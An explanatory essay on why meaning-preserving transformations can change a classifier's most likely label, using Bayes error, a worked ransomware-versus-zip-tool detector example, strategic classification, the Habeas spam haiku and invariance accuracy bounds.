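# Why semantics-preserving transformations can change the most likely label, and what this means for defining adversarial robustness

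## Likely labels, meaning-preserving changes and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, an email or a computer program, and returns one label from a fixed list. A malware detector, for example, labels a program "malicious" or "benign". An attacker can often make a classifier return the wrong label by changing the input in a way that a person would consider irrelevant to the label. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and a classifier's resistance to such changes its adversarial robustness.

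Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Robustness Against Relational Adversary*, a study of malware detection and image classification, that two inputs can have the same meaning but different most likely labels. Most work on the subject assumes that a change that preserves an input's meaning also preserves its label. Wang and colleagues' claim sounds like a contradiction, but whether it is one depends on what a label is.

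### The most likely label of an input

The clean distribution is the distribution of inputs and labels when nobody alters inputs to mislead the classifier. Write μ(x) for the probability of drawing the input x from it, and

η(x, l) = P(y = l | x)

for the probability that the label y is l, given that the input is x. The most likely label of x is the l for which η(x, l) is largest.

A hypothetical spam filter records only whether a message contains the word "invoice" and whether it has an attachment, so it has four possible inputs.

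| "Invoice" | Attachment | μ(x) | η(x, spam) | η(x, legitimate) | Most likely label | Share of all messages wrong under that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 50% | 0.10 | 0.90 | legitimate | 5% |
| yes | no | 20% | 0.30 | 0.70 | legitimate | 6% |
| no | yes | 20% | 0.40 | 0.60 | legitimate | 8% |
| yes | yes | 10% | 0.80 | 0.20 | spam | 2% |

The Bayes-optimal classifier gives every input its most likely label, and no classifier using the same features has higher accuracy on the clean distribution. The clean accuracy of a classifier f, the share of the clean distribution it labels correctly, is the sum of μ(x) η(x, f(x)) over all inputs x. Since f can assign each x a label independently of the others, giving each x its most likely label maximizes every term and therefore the sum.

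The error that remains is the Bayes error, which equals 1 minus the sum of μ(x) max η(x, l), where the maximum is over labels l. In the table it is 5 + 6 + 8 + 2 = 21%, so the best possible clean accuracy is 79%. Only additional features could lower this error, not more training data. With two labels, the Bayes error is the average of min(η, 1 − η), where η is the probability of one of them. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from this formula to estimate the Bayes error of real datasets. The Bayes error is zero only if the features always determine the label, a condition that Chowdhury and Urner (2021) call deterministic labels in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*.

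### The object behind the features

The invented filter receives only two yes-or-no answers about each email, whether it contains the word and whether it has an attachment, so many different emails produce the same input. Out of every 1,000 messages, 100 have both the word and an attachment, and of these, 80 are spam and 20 are ordinary bills from suppliers. All 100 have the same feature vector (the list of measurements that the classifier works from), so all 100 have the same most likely label, "spam".

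Each message also has a correct label, which is what the message actually is. For the 20 real bills, that label is "legitimate". The Bayes-optimal filter mislabels all 20, even though it has the lowest possible error rate overall.

Longer feature vectors make such collisions rarer but don't rule them out. Wang and colleagues used malware data that describe each Windows program with 22,761 yes-or-no entries, one for each system function a program might call. They note that ransomware and a harmless zip tool may still share a vector.

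So an object has a correct label of its own, while the most likely label depends on the object's feature vector and a stated distribution. The most likely label can therefore change even if no individual message does. Suppose spammers send fewer fake invoices, and the number of spam messages in that group falls from 80 to 10. The 20 real bills are now the majority, so the most likely label for a message with "invoice" and an attachment becomes "legitimate".

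The distribution includes how people assigned the labels, which causes trouble in practice. CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its makers searched the internet for pictures by class name, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and then asked people to remove the mislabelled ones. In effect, the labels describe the full-sized photographs. For a companion dataset, CIFAR-10H, other researchers showed people the shrunken test images and collected 47 to 63 answers for each. Ushio and colleagues reduced the ten classes to two, animals and everything else, and used the CIFAR-10H answers to estimate η. The Bayes error they calculated was higher than the 0.05% test error of an existing image classifier. No classifier can beat the true Bayes error, so the answers must have given poor estimates of η. They reflect how unsure people are about a tiny picture, not how often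 a picture with those pixels carries a given label in CIFAR-10.

### Changes that preserve meaning

A semantics-preserving transformation changes an input but leaves intact what matters for the task. For a program that is usually its behaviour. A programmer can, for example, rewrite a for loop as a while loop:

```
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) { total += a[i]; }

int i = 0;
while (i < n) { total += a[i]; i++; }
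```

The starting value moves in front of the loop and the update moves to the end of the body. Both versions add up the same numbers. Even this rewrite needs care. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* that if the body contains a "continue" statement, which jumps straight to the next iteration, a careless rewrite skips the update. They therefore attach conditions to each of their 51 rewriting rules, and they tested the results by running programs before and after rewriting. They found no difference in behaviour across 1,165 programs and 5,282 test inputs.

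Under this definition, whether a change preserves meaning depends on what matters for the task. *HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026), a benchmark for software that repairs bugs automatically, treats inserting a line that prints the word "log" as semantics-preserving. This works because the benchmark's tests check the value that a function returns and ignore what it prints. If the tests compared printed output, the same line would change the program's meaning.

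The standard example for text is a paraphrase. "The film was not worth the price of the ticket" and "The ticket cost more than the film deserved" express the same complaint, so a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative should give them the same label. Sentences can't be run to compare their results, so people have to judge whether they are equivalent.

For images, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, proposed a shift of colour. They describe each pixel by its hue, its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (how bright it is). Hue is a position on the colour wheel, written as a number from 0 to 1, with 1 meeting 0 again at red. A hue shift adds the same amount δ to every pixel:

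new hue = (old hue + δ) mod 1

Shifting an image's colours can turn a red car green or blue while leaving its outline and shading unchanged. The argument that this preserves meaning rests on psychology experiments that found people name objects by shape more than by colour. Wang and colleagues also treat colour shifts as meaning-preserving in their image experiments, but claim only that people can still classify most of the shifted images correctly.

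A non-semantic feature is a property that a semantics-preserving transformation can change. In these settings, examples include the hue of a picture, the name of a variable, and the choice between a "for" loop and a "while" loop.

### What an attacker can reach

The feasible set of an input x, written T(x), contains every input an attacker can reach from x. Researchers specify it in two quite different ways.

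One way to define the allowed changes is by numerical distance, so that the attacker may replace x with any z satisfying ‖z − x‖ ≤ r, for a small r. For images, distance is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel value. A small enough change is supposed to escape notice and so leave what the picture shows unchanged. Chowdhury and Urner doubt that a single r can suit a whole distribution, since the classes may lie far apart in one region and close together in another. They prove that if r is even slightly too large, then for some distributions the classifier with the best ordinary accuracy and the one with the best accuracy under attack disagree on half of all inputs.

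The other way is by rules. Wang and colleagues start from a relation R, a set of pairs (x, z) in which each pair is one permitted step from x to z. The feasible set is then

T(x) = everything that some chain of permitted steps reaches from x, including x itself.

Nothing limits how far apart x and z may be. Some rules work in only one direction. For example, a malware author can add superfluous system calls to a program, which changes entries of its feature vector from 0 to 1, but under that rule cannot change a 1 back to a 0. Other rules, such as hue shifts, are reversible. Reversible rules divide inputs into equivalence groups, such as all the hue shifts of one photograph, and the attacker can turn any member of a group into any other.

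Training a model to withstand small pixel changes can leave it vulnerable to changes defined by a rule, such as shifting an image's colors. Hosseini and Poovendran tested a network already trained to withstand small pixel changes. It classified 87.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 8.4% when the attacker could try up to 1,000 random shifts of hue and saturation on each image. Distance is hard to apply to program code, because anyone reading the code can see that a loop has changed. Partly for this reason, Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) use the word "generalizability" instead of "robustness" in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*.

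Once T(x) is fixed, a classifier f is robust at x if it gives every member of T(x) the same label as x. Its robust accuracy is the share of labelled inputs (x, y) at which f is robust and f(x) = y, so it cannot exceed clean accuracy. Robustness alone is easy to achieve. For example, a spam filter that labels every message legitimate is robust at every input, and with the numbers in the table above, its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 73%.

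### The usual description of an adversarial example

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) gives a typical formal definition. Given a classifier h and an input x with label y, an adversarial example is an input x′ that is similar to x but that h classifies wrongly, for instance because h(x′) ≠ y. This condition uses x's label to judge the prediction for x′, although nobody has established a label for x′ itself.

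Definitions based on meaning similarly borrow the original input's label. Hosseini and Poovendran drop the requirement of a small change and ask for an image in which a person recognises the same object as before but to which the classifier gives a different label. Rabin and colleagues test models of program code on the principle that equivalent programs should produce the same output. One model, which predicts the name of a Java method from its body, correctly predicted "compareTo" for one method. After they renamed a single variable from "other" to "var0", it predicted "getCount". The second prediction is a mistake because the method still compares two things.

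The step from "same meaning" to "same label" is an assumption. In their survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) write it as y′ = y and observe that paraphrasing, swapping words and most other text attacks depend on it. They also report an examination of existing attacks in which a significant portion of the altered texts no longer had their original label. They distinguish preserving semantics, which concerns the inputs x and x′, from preserving the label, which concerns y and y′.

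If y is the correct label, a transformation that preserves everything that matters for the task almost automatically preserves y, so a spam message stays spam. This isn't guaranteed if y is the most likely label. Suppose a spam message has a fake invoice attached, and the spammer replaces the word "invoice" in the text with "bill". The message has the same meaning and is still spam, but its features are now "no invoice, attachment", and the most likely label for that combination in the table is "legitimate". The Bayes-optimal filter would have stopped the first version but lets the second one through. The second version is therefore an adversarial example if y is the correct label, but not if y is the most likely label, because the filter's answer is then right for both versions.

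Current definitions do not always distinguish the correct label from the most likely one. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing with human viewers whether altered images look unmodified, assumes that the original image has exactly one correct label, but judges the altered image by the label that human annotators are most likely to give it. These labels will match for a clear photograph of a dog, but may differ for an email reduced to two features. In the usual description, an input that keeps its meaning keeps its label, but "label" could mean either the correct label of the object or the most likely label for its features.

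## How a feature without meaning changes the most likely label

The input to a classifier usually contains more information than matters for the task. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Wang and colleagues use this fact to explain how a transformation can preserve a program's meaning and still change its most likely label. They say the input has to contain information that is irrelevant to the essential semantics of the task but helps a classifier label more clean inputs correctly.

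Their example is about zip tools, which compress files, and ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. Both open many files, rewrite the contents and save the results, so a detector that doesn't run them may give them the same feature vector, x. The zip tools' developers then secretly agree to add a pattern that does nothing, just to set their programs apart from the ransomware. If the detector records only which system functions a program calls, the pattern could be a few pointless calls. A zip tool with the pattern has a new feature vector, z.

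Anyone can add the pattern to a program without changing what the program does, so changing x to z preserves semantics. But as long as the agreement stays secret, programs with vector z are zip tools, while programs with vector x are mostly ransomware. The two vectors therefore have different most likely labels.

### The example in numbers

The figures below are invented, because Wang and colleagues give none. Suppose 1,000 programs have feature vectors that are identical apart from the pattern, and 800 are ransomware and 200 are zip tools. The pattern is in 90% of the zip tools, and the rest lack it because their developers never heard of the agreement. It also appears by accident in 1% of the ransomware.

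| | Ransomware | Zip tools | Total | Most likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the pattern | 8 | 180 | 188 | zip tool |
| Without the pattern | 792 | 20 | 812 | ransomware |
| All | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | ransomware |

Bayes' rule turns the frequency of the pattern in each kind of program into the probability of each kind of program given the pattern:

P(zip tool | pattern) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.180 / 0.188 = 0.957

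P(ransomware | no pattern) = (0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.792 / 0.812 = 0.975

Writing the same rule in terms of odds makes it easier to see when the label changes. Before anyone looks for the pattern, the odds against a zip tool are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio of the pattern is its frequency in zip tools divided by its frequency in ransomware, 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. Finding the pattern multiplies the odds in favour of a zip tool by this ratio, from 1/4 to 22.5, which is again a probability of 0.957. The label changes if the likelihood ratio is larger than the odds against the new label, and here 90 is much larger than 4.

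A pattern found in 30% of the zip tools and 10% of the ransomware would not change the most likely label. Its likelihood ratio is 3, and 60 zip tools and 80 pieces of ransomware would have it. But several weak features can change the label together. If they occur independently of one another within each kind of program, their likelihood ratios multiply. Four features that are each 1.5 times as common in zip tools have a combined ratio of about 5.1, which exceeds the 4 to 1 odds in favor of ransomware.

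The absence of the pattern is evidence too. Write N = 1 if a program has the pattern and N = 0 if it doesn't, and let a and b be the two labels, with the pattern more common under b. Among programs that are otherwise alike, the most likely label is a without the pattern and b with it exactly when

P(N = 0 | b) / P(N = 0 | a) < P(a) / P(b) < P(N = 1 | b) / P(N = 1 | a)

In the example, a is ransomware and the three numbers are 0.10, 4 and 90. If the pattern's frequencies stayed the same, the condition would hold for any share of ransomware between about 9% and 99%. If the share were 40%, the most likely label for all 1,000 programs before the agreement would be "zip tool". Afterwards, the programs without the pattern would be 396 pieces of ransomware and 60 zip tools, so their most likely label would be "ransomware", even though nobody had changed those 60 zip tools.

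### When the feature makes no difference

Split the input into a part S that bears on meaning and a non-semantic part N. A semantics-preserving transformation can change N from n to n′ but leaves S as it was. Suppose the label Y is independent of N given S, which means that N adds nothing about the label for someone who already knows S. Then for every label l and every value s of S,

P(Y = l | S = s, N = n) = P(Y = l | S = s) = P(Y = l | S = s, N = n′)

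provided that both inputs occur in the clean distribution. All the label probabilities are the same before and after the transformation, so the most likely label is the same as well. Under this kind of independence, no semantics-preserving transformation can change it.

N can therefore change the most likely label only if S leaves the label uncertain. If S determines the label, every probability in the line above is 0 or 1, whatever N is. Suppose the detector ran each of the 1,000 programs in isolation and recorded whether the program demanded money. S would then separate the 800 pieces of ransomware from the 200 zip tools. The pattern would still be 90 times as common in zip tools, but it could no longer change any program's most likely label. A correlation between N and the label over the whole dataset is not enough, because it may vanish among inputs with the same S.

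In the example, S leaves doubt about the label because it contains only the behaviour that the detector records. To change the most likely label, N must provide strong enough evidence about what S leaves uncertain. The closer S comes to settling the label, the stronger that evidence has to be. If 99.9% of the programs that share a vector were ransomware, the odds against a zip tool would be 999 to 1. Even with the likelihood ratio of 90, a program with the pattern would then have only an 8% probability of being a zip tool.

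The second condition in Wang and colleagues' appendix, that the extra information raises clean accuracy, is stricter than requiring dependence. A classifier that ignores N can give each program the most common label among programs with the same S. Using N improves accuracy only if a different label is more common among those programs for some value of N, which is also the condition for the most likely label to change. The pattern found in 30% of zip tools and 10% of ransomware carries information about the label, but the most accurate detector would give the same answers without it.

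### Finding the pattern and adding it

Suppose a ransomware author learns about the pattern and copies it. The ransomware now has the vector z, and on the clean distribution 95.7% of programs with that vector are zip tools. The author has changed the evidence about the program but not its behaviour, since it still encrypts files and demands money.

The figure of 95.7% describes programs whose authors included or omitted the pattern in the usual way. It does not apply to programs that somebody has since turned into z. With the numbers above, the share of ransomware among programs with the pattern depends on how the pattern got there:

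| How the pattern got into the programs | Share that is ransomware |
|---|---|
| In the usual way, on the clean distribution | 4.3% |
| Someone adds it to all the programs that lack it, and mixes them with those that already had it | 80% |
| Someone adds it to programs picked at random from those that lack it | 97.5% |
| A ransomware author adds it to ransomware | 100% |

All these programs have the same features, so no detector that sees only the features can tell the four situations apart.

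Research on strategic classification, which studies people who change their features to get a better result from a classifier, must account for the same difference. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) treats each such change as an intervention in a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable that computes it from its causes and random noise. For the programs with a shared vector, one equation makes a program ransomware 80% of the time. Another gives the pattern to 90% of zip tools and 1% of ransomware, so the causal arrow runs from the label Y to the feature N.

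To work out the label of a program after someone adds the pattern to it, start with what its original features reveal. It lacked the pattern, so it is ransomware with probability 0.975. Then replace the equation for N with N := 1, and recompute everything that depends on N. The equation for Y doesn't contain N, so the probability stays at 0.975. Writing Y[N := 1] for the label that a program would have if someone gave it the pattern,

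P(Y = ransomware | S = s, N = 1) = 0.043

P(Y[N := 1] = ransomware | S = s, N = 0) = 0.975

The quantity in the first line determines the most likely label of z. The second line is a counterfactual of the form Miller and colleagues use to describe a person's label after the person has adapted to a classifier.

The result would be different if the feature caused the label. Miller and colleagues imagine a company that hires software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. An applicant who adds contributions becomes more skilled if contributing builds skill, but only looks more skilled if skilled engineers simply contribute more. The company could see the same correlation in its data in both cases.

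Observational data alone generally cannot determine the direction of such an arrow. Miller and colleagues prove a related result, under the assumption that changing a cause can always improve its effect. Suppose a procedure could find a classifier that encourages real improvement whenever one exists. Anyone who knew which variables were directly linked could then use the procedure to find the direction of every link. For the same reason, the table of 1,000 programs does not show that the pattern is meaningless. That knowledge has to come from an understanding of how programs run.

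Miller and colleagues call a change "gaming" if it alters the classifier's prediction but not the true label, and "improvement" if it alters both for the better. By this definition, a ransomware author who copies the pattern is gaming the detector, and so are the zip tools' developers, although their pattern makes the detector more accurate. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the words often carry a moral judgement, usually from the standpoint of whoever runs the system.

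Miller and colleagues also criticise the assumption, made in much of the earlier work on strategic classification, that a function maps a person's features to their true quality, whatever the person has done to those features. They call this the strongest possible causal model, since it assumes that the features cause the label and fully determine it. In the zip tool example, it would mean that ransomware becomes a zip tool when its author adds a few pointless calls.

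A classifier that uses only a non-causal feature can still encourage real improvement. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which changing the feature together with its cause is easier than faking the feature alone. For instance, the easiest way for an applicant to contribute more might be to become a better programmer. A semantics-preserving transformation can't produce this kind of improvement, because it keeps everything that matters for the task fixed.

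### What happens once attackers adapt

Wang and colleagues do not expect the pattern to work forever. Ransomware authors will eventually discover and copy it, or zip tool developers may gradually stop using it. The following table extends the invented numbers, keeping the pattern in 90% of zip tools while the share of ransomware that contains it grows.

| Share of ransomware with the pattern | Likelihood ratio of the pattern | P(ransomware), pattern present | P(ransomware), pattern absent |
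|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 4.3% | 97.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 30.8% | 97.3% |
| 22.5% | 4 | 50.0% | 96.9% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 69.0% | 95.2% |
| 90% | 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 81.5% | 28.6% |

Once more than 22.5% of ransomware has the pattern, the most likely label for programs with it returns to "ransomware". At 90%, the pattern is equally common in both kinds of program, so it carries no information, and the probability of ransomware is again 80% with or without it. If ransomware authors kept copying the pattern until more than 97.5% of ransomware had it, the most likely label for programs *without* it would become "zip tool".

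The same thing happens if the zip tools drop the pattern. Once only 1% of zip tools have it, the pattern appears in 2 zip tools and 8 pieces of ransomware, and ransomware again makes up 80% of programs both with and without it. This change involves no attacker. When ransomware authors copy the pattern instead, the new mixture of programs is not strictly a clean distribution, but in practice anyone who collects new malware for training will collect these programs too.

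Email provides a similar example. In August 2002 a company called Habeas introduced a haiku that senders could put in their message headers, the technical lines that most readers never see. Popular spam filters checked for the poem and let through messages that contained it. According to O'Brien's *US attorney looks for poetic justice in fight against spam*, private users could include it for free, while bulk mailers paid. Habeas used a poem because the law specifically protects poetry, whereas a header tag would normally be too short for copyright. The poem also contained a trademark. Habeas could therefore sue spammers who copied it, and soon announced its first two cases.

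The haiku did not affect what a message was selling or whether the recipient had asked for it. Unlike the zip tools' pattern, it was public, so only the threat of a lawsuit kept spammers from using it. For over a year this worked well enough that filters treated the haiku as evidence of legitimate mail. *Habeas* (2004), a notice of 12 January to users of the spam filter SpamSieve, recalls that the mark "used to be a very good indication that the message was good", but advises them to switch off the setting that relied on it because spammers had started to copy it. A week later, The Register's *Beware the Habeas Joe Job* (2004) reported that hundreds of hijacked home computers were sending marked messages advertising online pharmacies.

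Another filter, SpamAssassin, gave messages with the haiku a score of −8, which counted heavily in their favour. In *SA rules adjustment*, a post to a mailing list for developers of the Evolution email program, guenther (2004) pointed out that this score came from tests run before the forgeries began and was now letting through spam that the filter would otherwise have caught. guenther suspected that most users were getting more spam with the haiku than legitimate mail with it, but gave no counts. guenther proposed setting the score to 0 and keeping the haiku out of the part of SpamAssassin that learns from past mail. Otherwise, that part would learn to associate the haiku with spam and give worse scores to honest senders who used it. This would be like the last row of the table in the invented example, where the pattern has become slight evidence of ransomware.

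A less clear-cut example is HTTPS, the encrypted connection that browsers mark with a padlock. Encryption protects data on its way to a website, but has no bearing on whether the site is a phishing site, a fake built to steal passwords. In APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2018), the security company PhishLabs counted 54,631 phishing sites from the third quarter of 2017. Almost a quarter of them used HTTPS, compared with less than 3% a year earlier. Phishers could get the necessary certificates free from an automated service. PhishLabs attributed some of the rise to the growing use of HTTPS among legitimate sites. But the padlock would have remained equally good evidence of a legitimate site only if the share of legitimate sites using it had also grown about eightfold that year.

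More recent figures show that such a feature can be weak evidence. Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*, looked for certificates belonging to Danish web addresses. They found one for 35.4% of 762 phishing domains, 88.1% of 1,260 popular domains and 42.6% of 2,000 less popular domains, though their data source may have missed some. Having a certificate therefore favours "popular" over "phishing" by a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, but favours "less popular" over "phishing" by only 1.2. If the same frequencies hold among sites that are otherwise alike, a certificate changes the most likely label between "phishing" and "popular" when phishing makes up between 16% and 71% of those sites. Between "phishing" and "less popular", the range is only 47% to 55%. Pelekoudas and colleagues also examined several other features of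 certificates and domain names, and concluded that none of them reliably identifies phishing by itself.

### Features that differ by habit

The zip example looks contrived because it depends on a conspiracy. The 2022 version of the work, *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* by Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, gives a more ordinary one. A piece of malware can call either of two system functions for the same purpose, an open-source one or a secured version that requires authentication. Most malware authors use the open-source one because it is convenient, so calling it is a strong sign of malware. A more capable attacker may get past the authentication, call the secured function instead and escape detection.

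Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the programs that need the function are malware, and that 95% of the malware but only 30% of the harmless programs call the open-source version. Then 76% of the programs that call the open-source version are malware, compared with 7% of those that call the secured one. If a malware author swaps the open-source call for the secured one, the most likely label changes from "malicious" to "benign", even though the malware does the same damage. The correlation comes from what malware authors find convenient, not from an agreed signal, and lasts only while the secured version is more trouble than it is worth to them. The paper describes a detector that relies on this correlation as giving a "false sense of security".

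They consider this situation common in the analysis of programs but don't measure how common. There are certainly many features that could behave this way. For their malware experiments, Wang and colleagues collected nearly 2,000 groups of interchangeable Windows functions, using four patterns in the names:

- The same function may come in several library files. For example, memcpy, which copies a block of memory, is in crtdll.dll, msvcr90.dll and msvcr110.dll.
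- A function may have an extended version, with "Ex" at the end of its name.
- Functions that handle text may come in one version for single-byte characters, ending in "A", and another for wide characters, ending in "W".
- A function may have a secure version that ends in "_s".

Every copy of memcpy does the same job, but which one a program uses depends largely on the compiler that built it. The choice may therefore be a clue to who wrote the program and when. About 500 of the groups of interchangeable functions have more than two members, and the largest has 23. A program can call any combination of those 23 to do the same job, so this group alone allows 2²³ − 1, or more than eight million, feature vectors with the same meaning. These need not all have the same most likely label.

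## The accuracy lost when equivalent inputs must share a label

An attacker can't use the secret pattern to fool a detector that ignores it, but ignoring the pattern also discards information about ordinary programs. How much accuracy the detector loses depends on which inputs an attacker can turn into which others, and on how often each input occurs.

Wang and colleagues treat the transformations as a graph, in which each input is a point and each permitted step from x to z is an arrow. The feasible set T(x) contains the inputs that arrows from x lead to. A classifier is robust at every input exactly when it gives the same label to both ends of every arrow. It must then give the same label to all inputs linked by a chain of arrows, whichever way the arrows point. Otherwise, some arrow in the chain would join two inputs with different labels, and an attacker could change the label in a single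 step.

If the rules are reversible, the sets of linked inputs are the equivalence groups. An invariant classifier gives every input in a group the same label.

### The price of invariance

The Bayes-optimal classifier chooses the best label for each input separately:

best clean accuracy = Σ over inputs x of max over l of μ(x) η(x, l)

An invariant classifier has only one choice per group:

best invariant accuracy = Σ over groups C of max over l of [Σ over x in C of μ(x) η(x, l)]

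The difference is the accuracy lost by requiring equivalent inputs to share a label. It is never negative, and it is zero if every group has a label that is a most likely label for all its members.

The 1,000 programs of the ransomware example form one group with two members, the vector with the pattern and the vector without it:

best clean accuracy = 0.180 + 0.792 = 0.972

best invariant accuracy = max(0.180 + 0.020, 0.008 + 0.792) = 0.800

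Requiring equivalent programs to share a label lowers the best achievable accuracy by 17.2 percentage points. Each vector has a margin, which is the probability of its most likely label minus the probability of the other label. The margin is 0.180 − 0.008 = 0.172 for programs with the pattern and 0.792 − 0.020 = 0.772 for programs without it. An invariant detector must give both vectors the same label, so it loses accuracy equal to one of these margins, and the best invariant detector loses the smaller one. The loss is therefore small if the inputs that get their less likely label are rare, or if their two labels were almost equally likely.

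Wang and colleagues also prove that giving the attacker one more transformation never raises the best invariant accuracy, and lowers it only if the new transformation connects two sets of inputs with different most likely labels. The spam filter from the first section, which has four possible inputs, illustrates both cases. Suppose a sender can replace "invoice" with another word, or the reverse, and can also move a document between an attachment and the body of the message.

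| What senders can change | Inputs that must share a label | Best invariant accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 79% |
| The word | Those with an attachment; those without | 75% |
| The attachment | Those with "invoice"; those without | 73% |
| Both | All four | 73% |

The accuracy lost by adding a rule depends on which rules are already in place. If the word rule comes first, it lowers accuracy by 4 points, and adding the attachment rule lowers it by another 2. In the opposite order, the attachment rule lowers accuracy by 6 points and the word rule doesn't lower it further, because the best label for both groups is already "legitimate".

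### How much copying makes the pattern worthless

The 97.2% accuracy lasts only while ransomware authors leave the pattern alone. Suppose a share q of the 792 pieces of ransomware without the pattern now add it. A detector that uses the pattern takes all of these for zip tools, so its accuracy is

0.972 − 0.792q

If all of them add it, accuracy falls to 18%, because the detector is right only about the 180 zip tools that have the pattern. A detector that ignores the pattern is 80% accurate for any q. The two detectors are equally accurate when q = 0.172 / 0.792, or about 22%.

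At that point, 172 pieces of ransomware have copied the pattern and 8 had it by accident, for a total of 180, which is also the number of zip tools with the pattern. The detectors disagree only about programs with the pattern, so they are equally accurate when half of those programs are ransomware. The earlier table puts this turning point at 22.5% because it counted all 800 pieces of ransomware, including the 8.

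Accuracy gives equal weight to a blocked zip tool and a missed piece of ransomware, which few users would accept. On clean data, the detector that uses the pattern blocks 20 zip tools and misses 8 pieces of ransomware. The detector that ignores it misses no ransomware but blocks all 200 zip tools. If a miss counts as much as ten blocked zip tools, the totals are 100 for the first detector and 200 for the second. Ten more misses would erase that difference, so the first detector loses its advantage once attackers add the pattern to about 1.3% of the ransomware that lacks it.

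That detector's robust accuracy is also 18% if programmers can add the pattern but not remove it. If they can do both, its robust accuracy is zero, because they can then change the label it gives any program. But the zero figure counts zip tools whose developers remove the pattern, which they have no reason to do because it would get their own product blocked.

### One-way and two-way transformations

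If x can become z and both have the same most likely label, a robust classifier loses no accuracy. The weaker pattern from the previous section, found in 30% of zip tools and 10% of ransomware, is an example.

If x and z can each be transformed into the other and their most likely labels differ, a robust classifier loses clean accuracy, as the detector does when it ignores the secret pattern. But the robust classifier achieves the highest possible robust accuracy. On the 1,000 programs, this is 80%, compared with zero for the Bayes-optimal detector when programmers can both add and remove the pattern.

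Invariance can reduce even robust accuracy when an input x can be transformed into either z₁ or z₂, which have different labels, and neither can be transformed back into x. Wang and colleagues associate this pattern with code injection, where x might be an abstract function and z₁ and z₂ implementations of it for different purposes. They argue that giving all three the same label makes no sense in most cases.

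In Wang and colleagues' numerical example, x has a probability of 0.02, z₁ and z₂ have 0.49 each, and every label is certain. A classifier that labels each input correctly has a clean accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 98%, because an attacker can exploit only x. An invariant classifier must give all three inputs the same label, and Wang and colleagues put its accuracy at 49% at most. This holds only if x's label differs from both of the others, which requires at least three labels. If x has the same label as z₁, an invariant classifier can reach 51%. In either case, it mislabels z₁ or z₂, which is 49% of inputs, to remove a vulnerability at x, which makes up only 2%.

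Whether separate labels are better depends on how common x is. Suppose x has the same label as z₁. Labelling z₁ and z₂ separately is robustly correct on both of them but not on x, whereas using the label of x and z₁ throughout is robustly correct on those two but not on z₂. Separate labels therefore give higher robust accuracy only if z₂ is more common than x.

One-way rules, such as the one that allows superfluous system calls, can join far more inputs than this. Anyone could in principle add calls to any program until it called all 22,761 functions in the malware data, so the rule connects every feature vector to the one that is all 1s. A detector that was robust at every input would therefore have to give every program the same label. It would be right half the time on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless programs, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues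 therefore enforce invariance only for interchangeable functions, where the changes are reversible, and handle added calls by another method.

### Why invariance within a group costs no robust accuracy

For two-way transformations there is a general guarantee. Theorem 1 in the 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues is that some classifier has the highest possible robust accuracy and also gives every member of each equivalence group the same label. The proof changes one label at a time:

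1. Take a classifier f with the highest robust accuracy. If it already gives each group a single label, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, some group contains inputs x and z with f(x) ≠ f(z).
2. Change the label of z to f(x), and leave all other labels alone.
3. Consider any input w from which an attacker can reach neither x nor z. The classifier's labels on T(w) are the same as before, so nothing changes for w.
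4. Now consider any w from which an attacker can reach x or z. Since x and z can reach each other, the attacker can reach both. But f gave them different labels, so f was not robust at w to begin with, and the change cannot make things worse.
5. Robust accuracy has therefore not fallen. Repeat until every group has a single label.

Step 4 fails for one-way transformations. In the case with masses 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49, an attacker starting from z₁ cannot reach x or z₂. The classifier is therefore robust at z₁ even though the three labels differ, and making the labels equal lowers accuracy.

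The theorem assumes that the classifier can be any function from inputs to labels. Under that assumption, a designer can replace each input with one fixed representative of its group before classifying it, without lowering robust accuracy. Requiring invariance can therefore lower only clean accuracy.

### The same limit for symmetric networks

Researchers who study symmetry in neural networks reached a matching formula by a different route. They build networks whose output stays the same when someone rotates or mirrors the input, so that the network doesn't have to learn this from examples. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, worked out what such a network loses if the labels don't share its symmetry. (The first author is Dian Wang, not the Yizhen Wang of the malware papers.)

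In each group of inputs that the symmetry connects, the majority label is the one with the most probability. The group's total dissent is the probability of drawing one of its inputs with any other label. An invariant classifier's error is at least the sum of total dissent over all groups, and a sufficiently flexible classifier can reach this limit by giving each group its majority label. This result assumes that each input has exactly one true label, so the Bayes error is zero and the summed dissent is exactly the accuracy lost to invariance. The formula for malware also covers inputs whose label is uncertain.

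The paper's smallest example has four inputs and a transformation that swaps x₀ with x₁ and x₂ with x₃. The inputs x₀ and x₁ have probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 and different labels, while x₂ and x₃ have the same label. The best invariant classifier gives x₀ and x₁ the label of x₁, so it misclassifies x₀ and has an error of 0.3.

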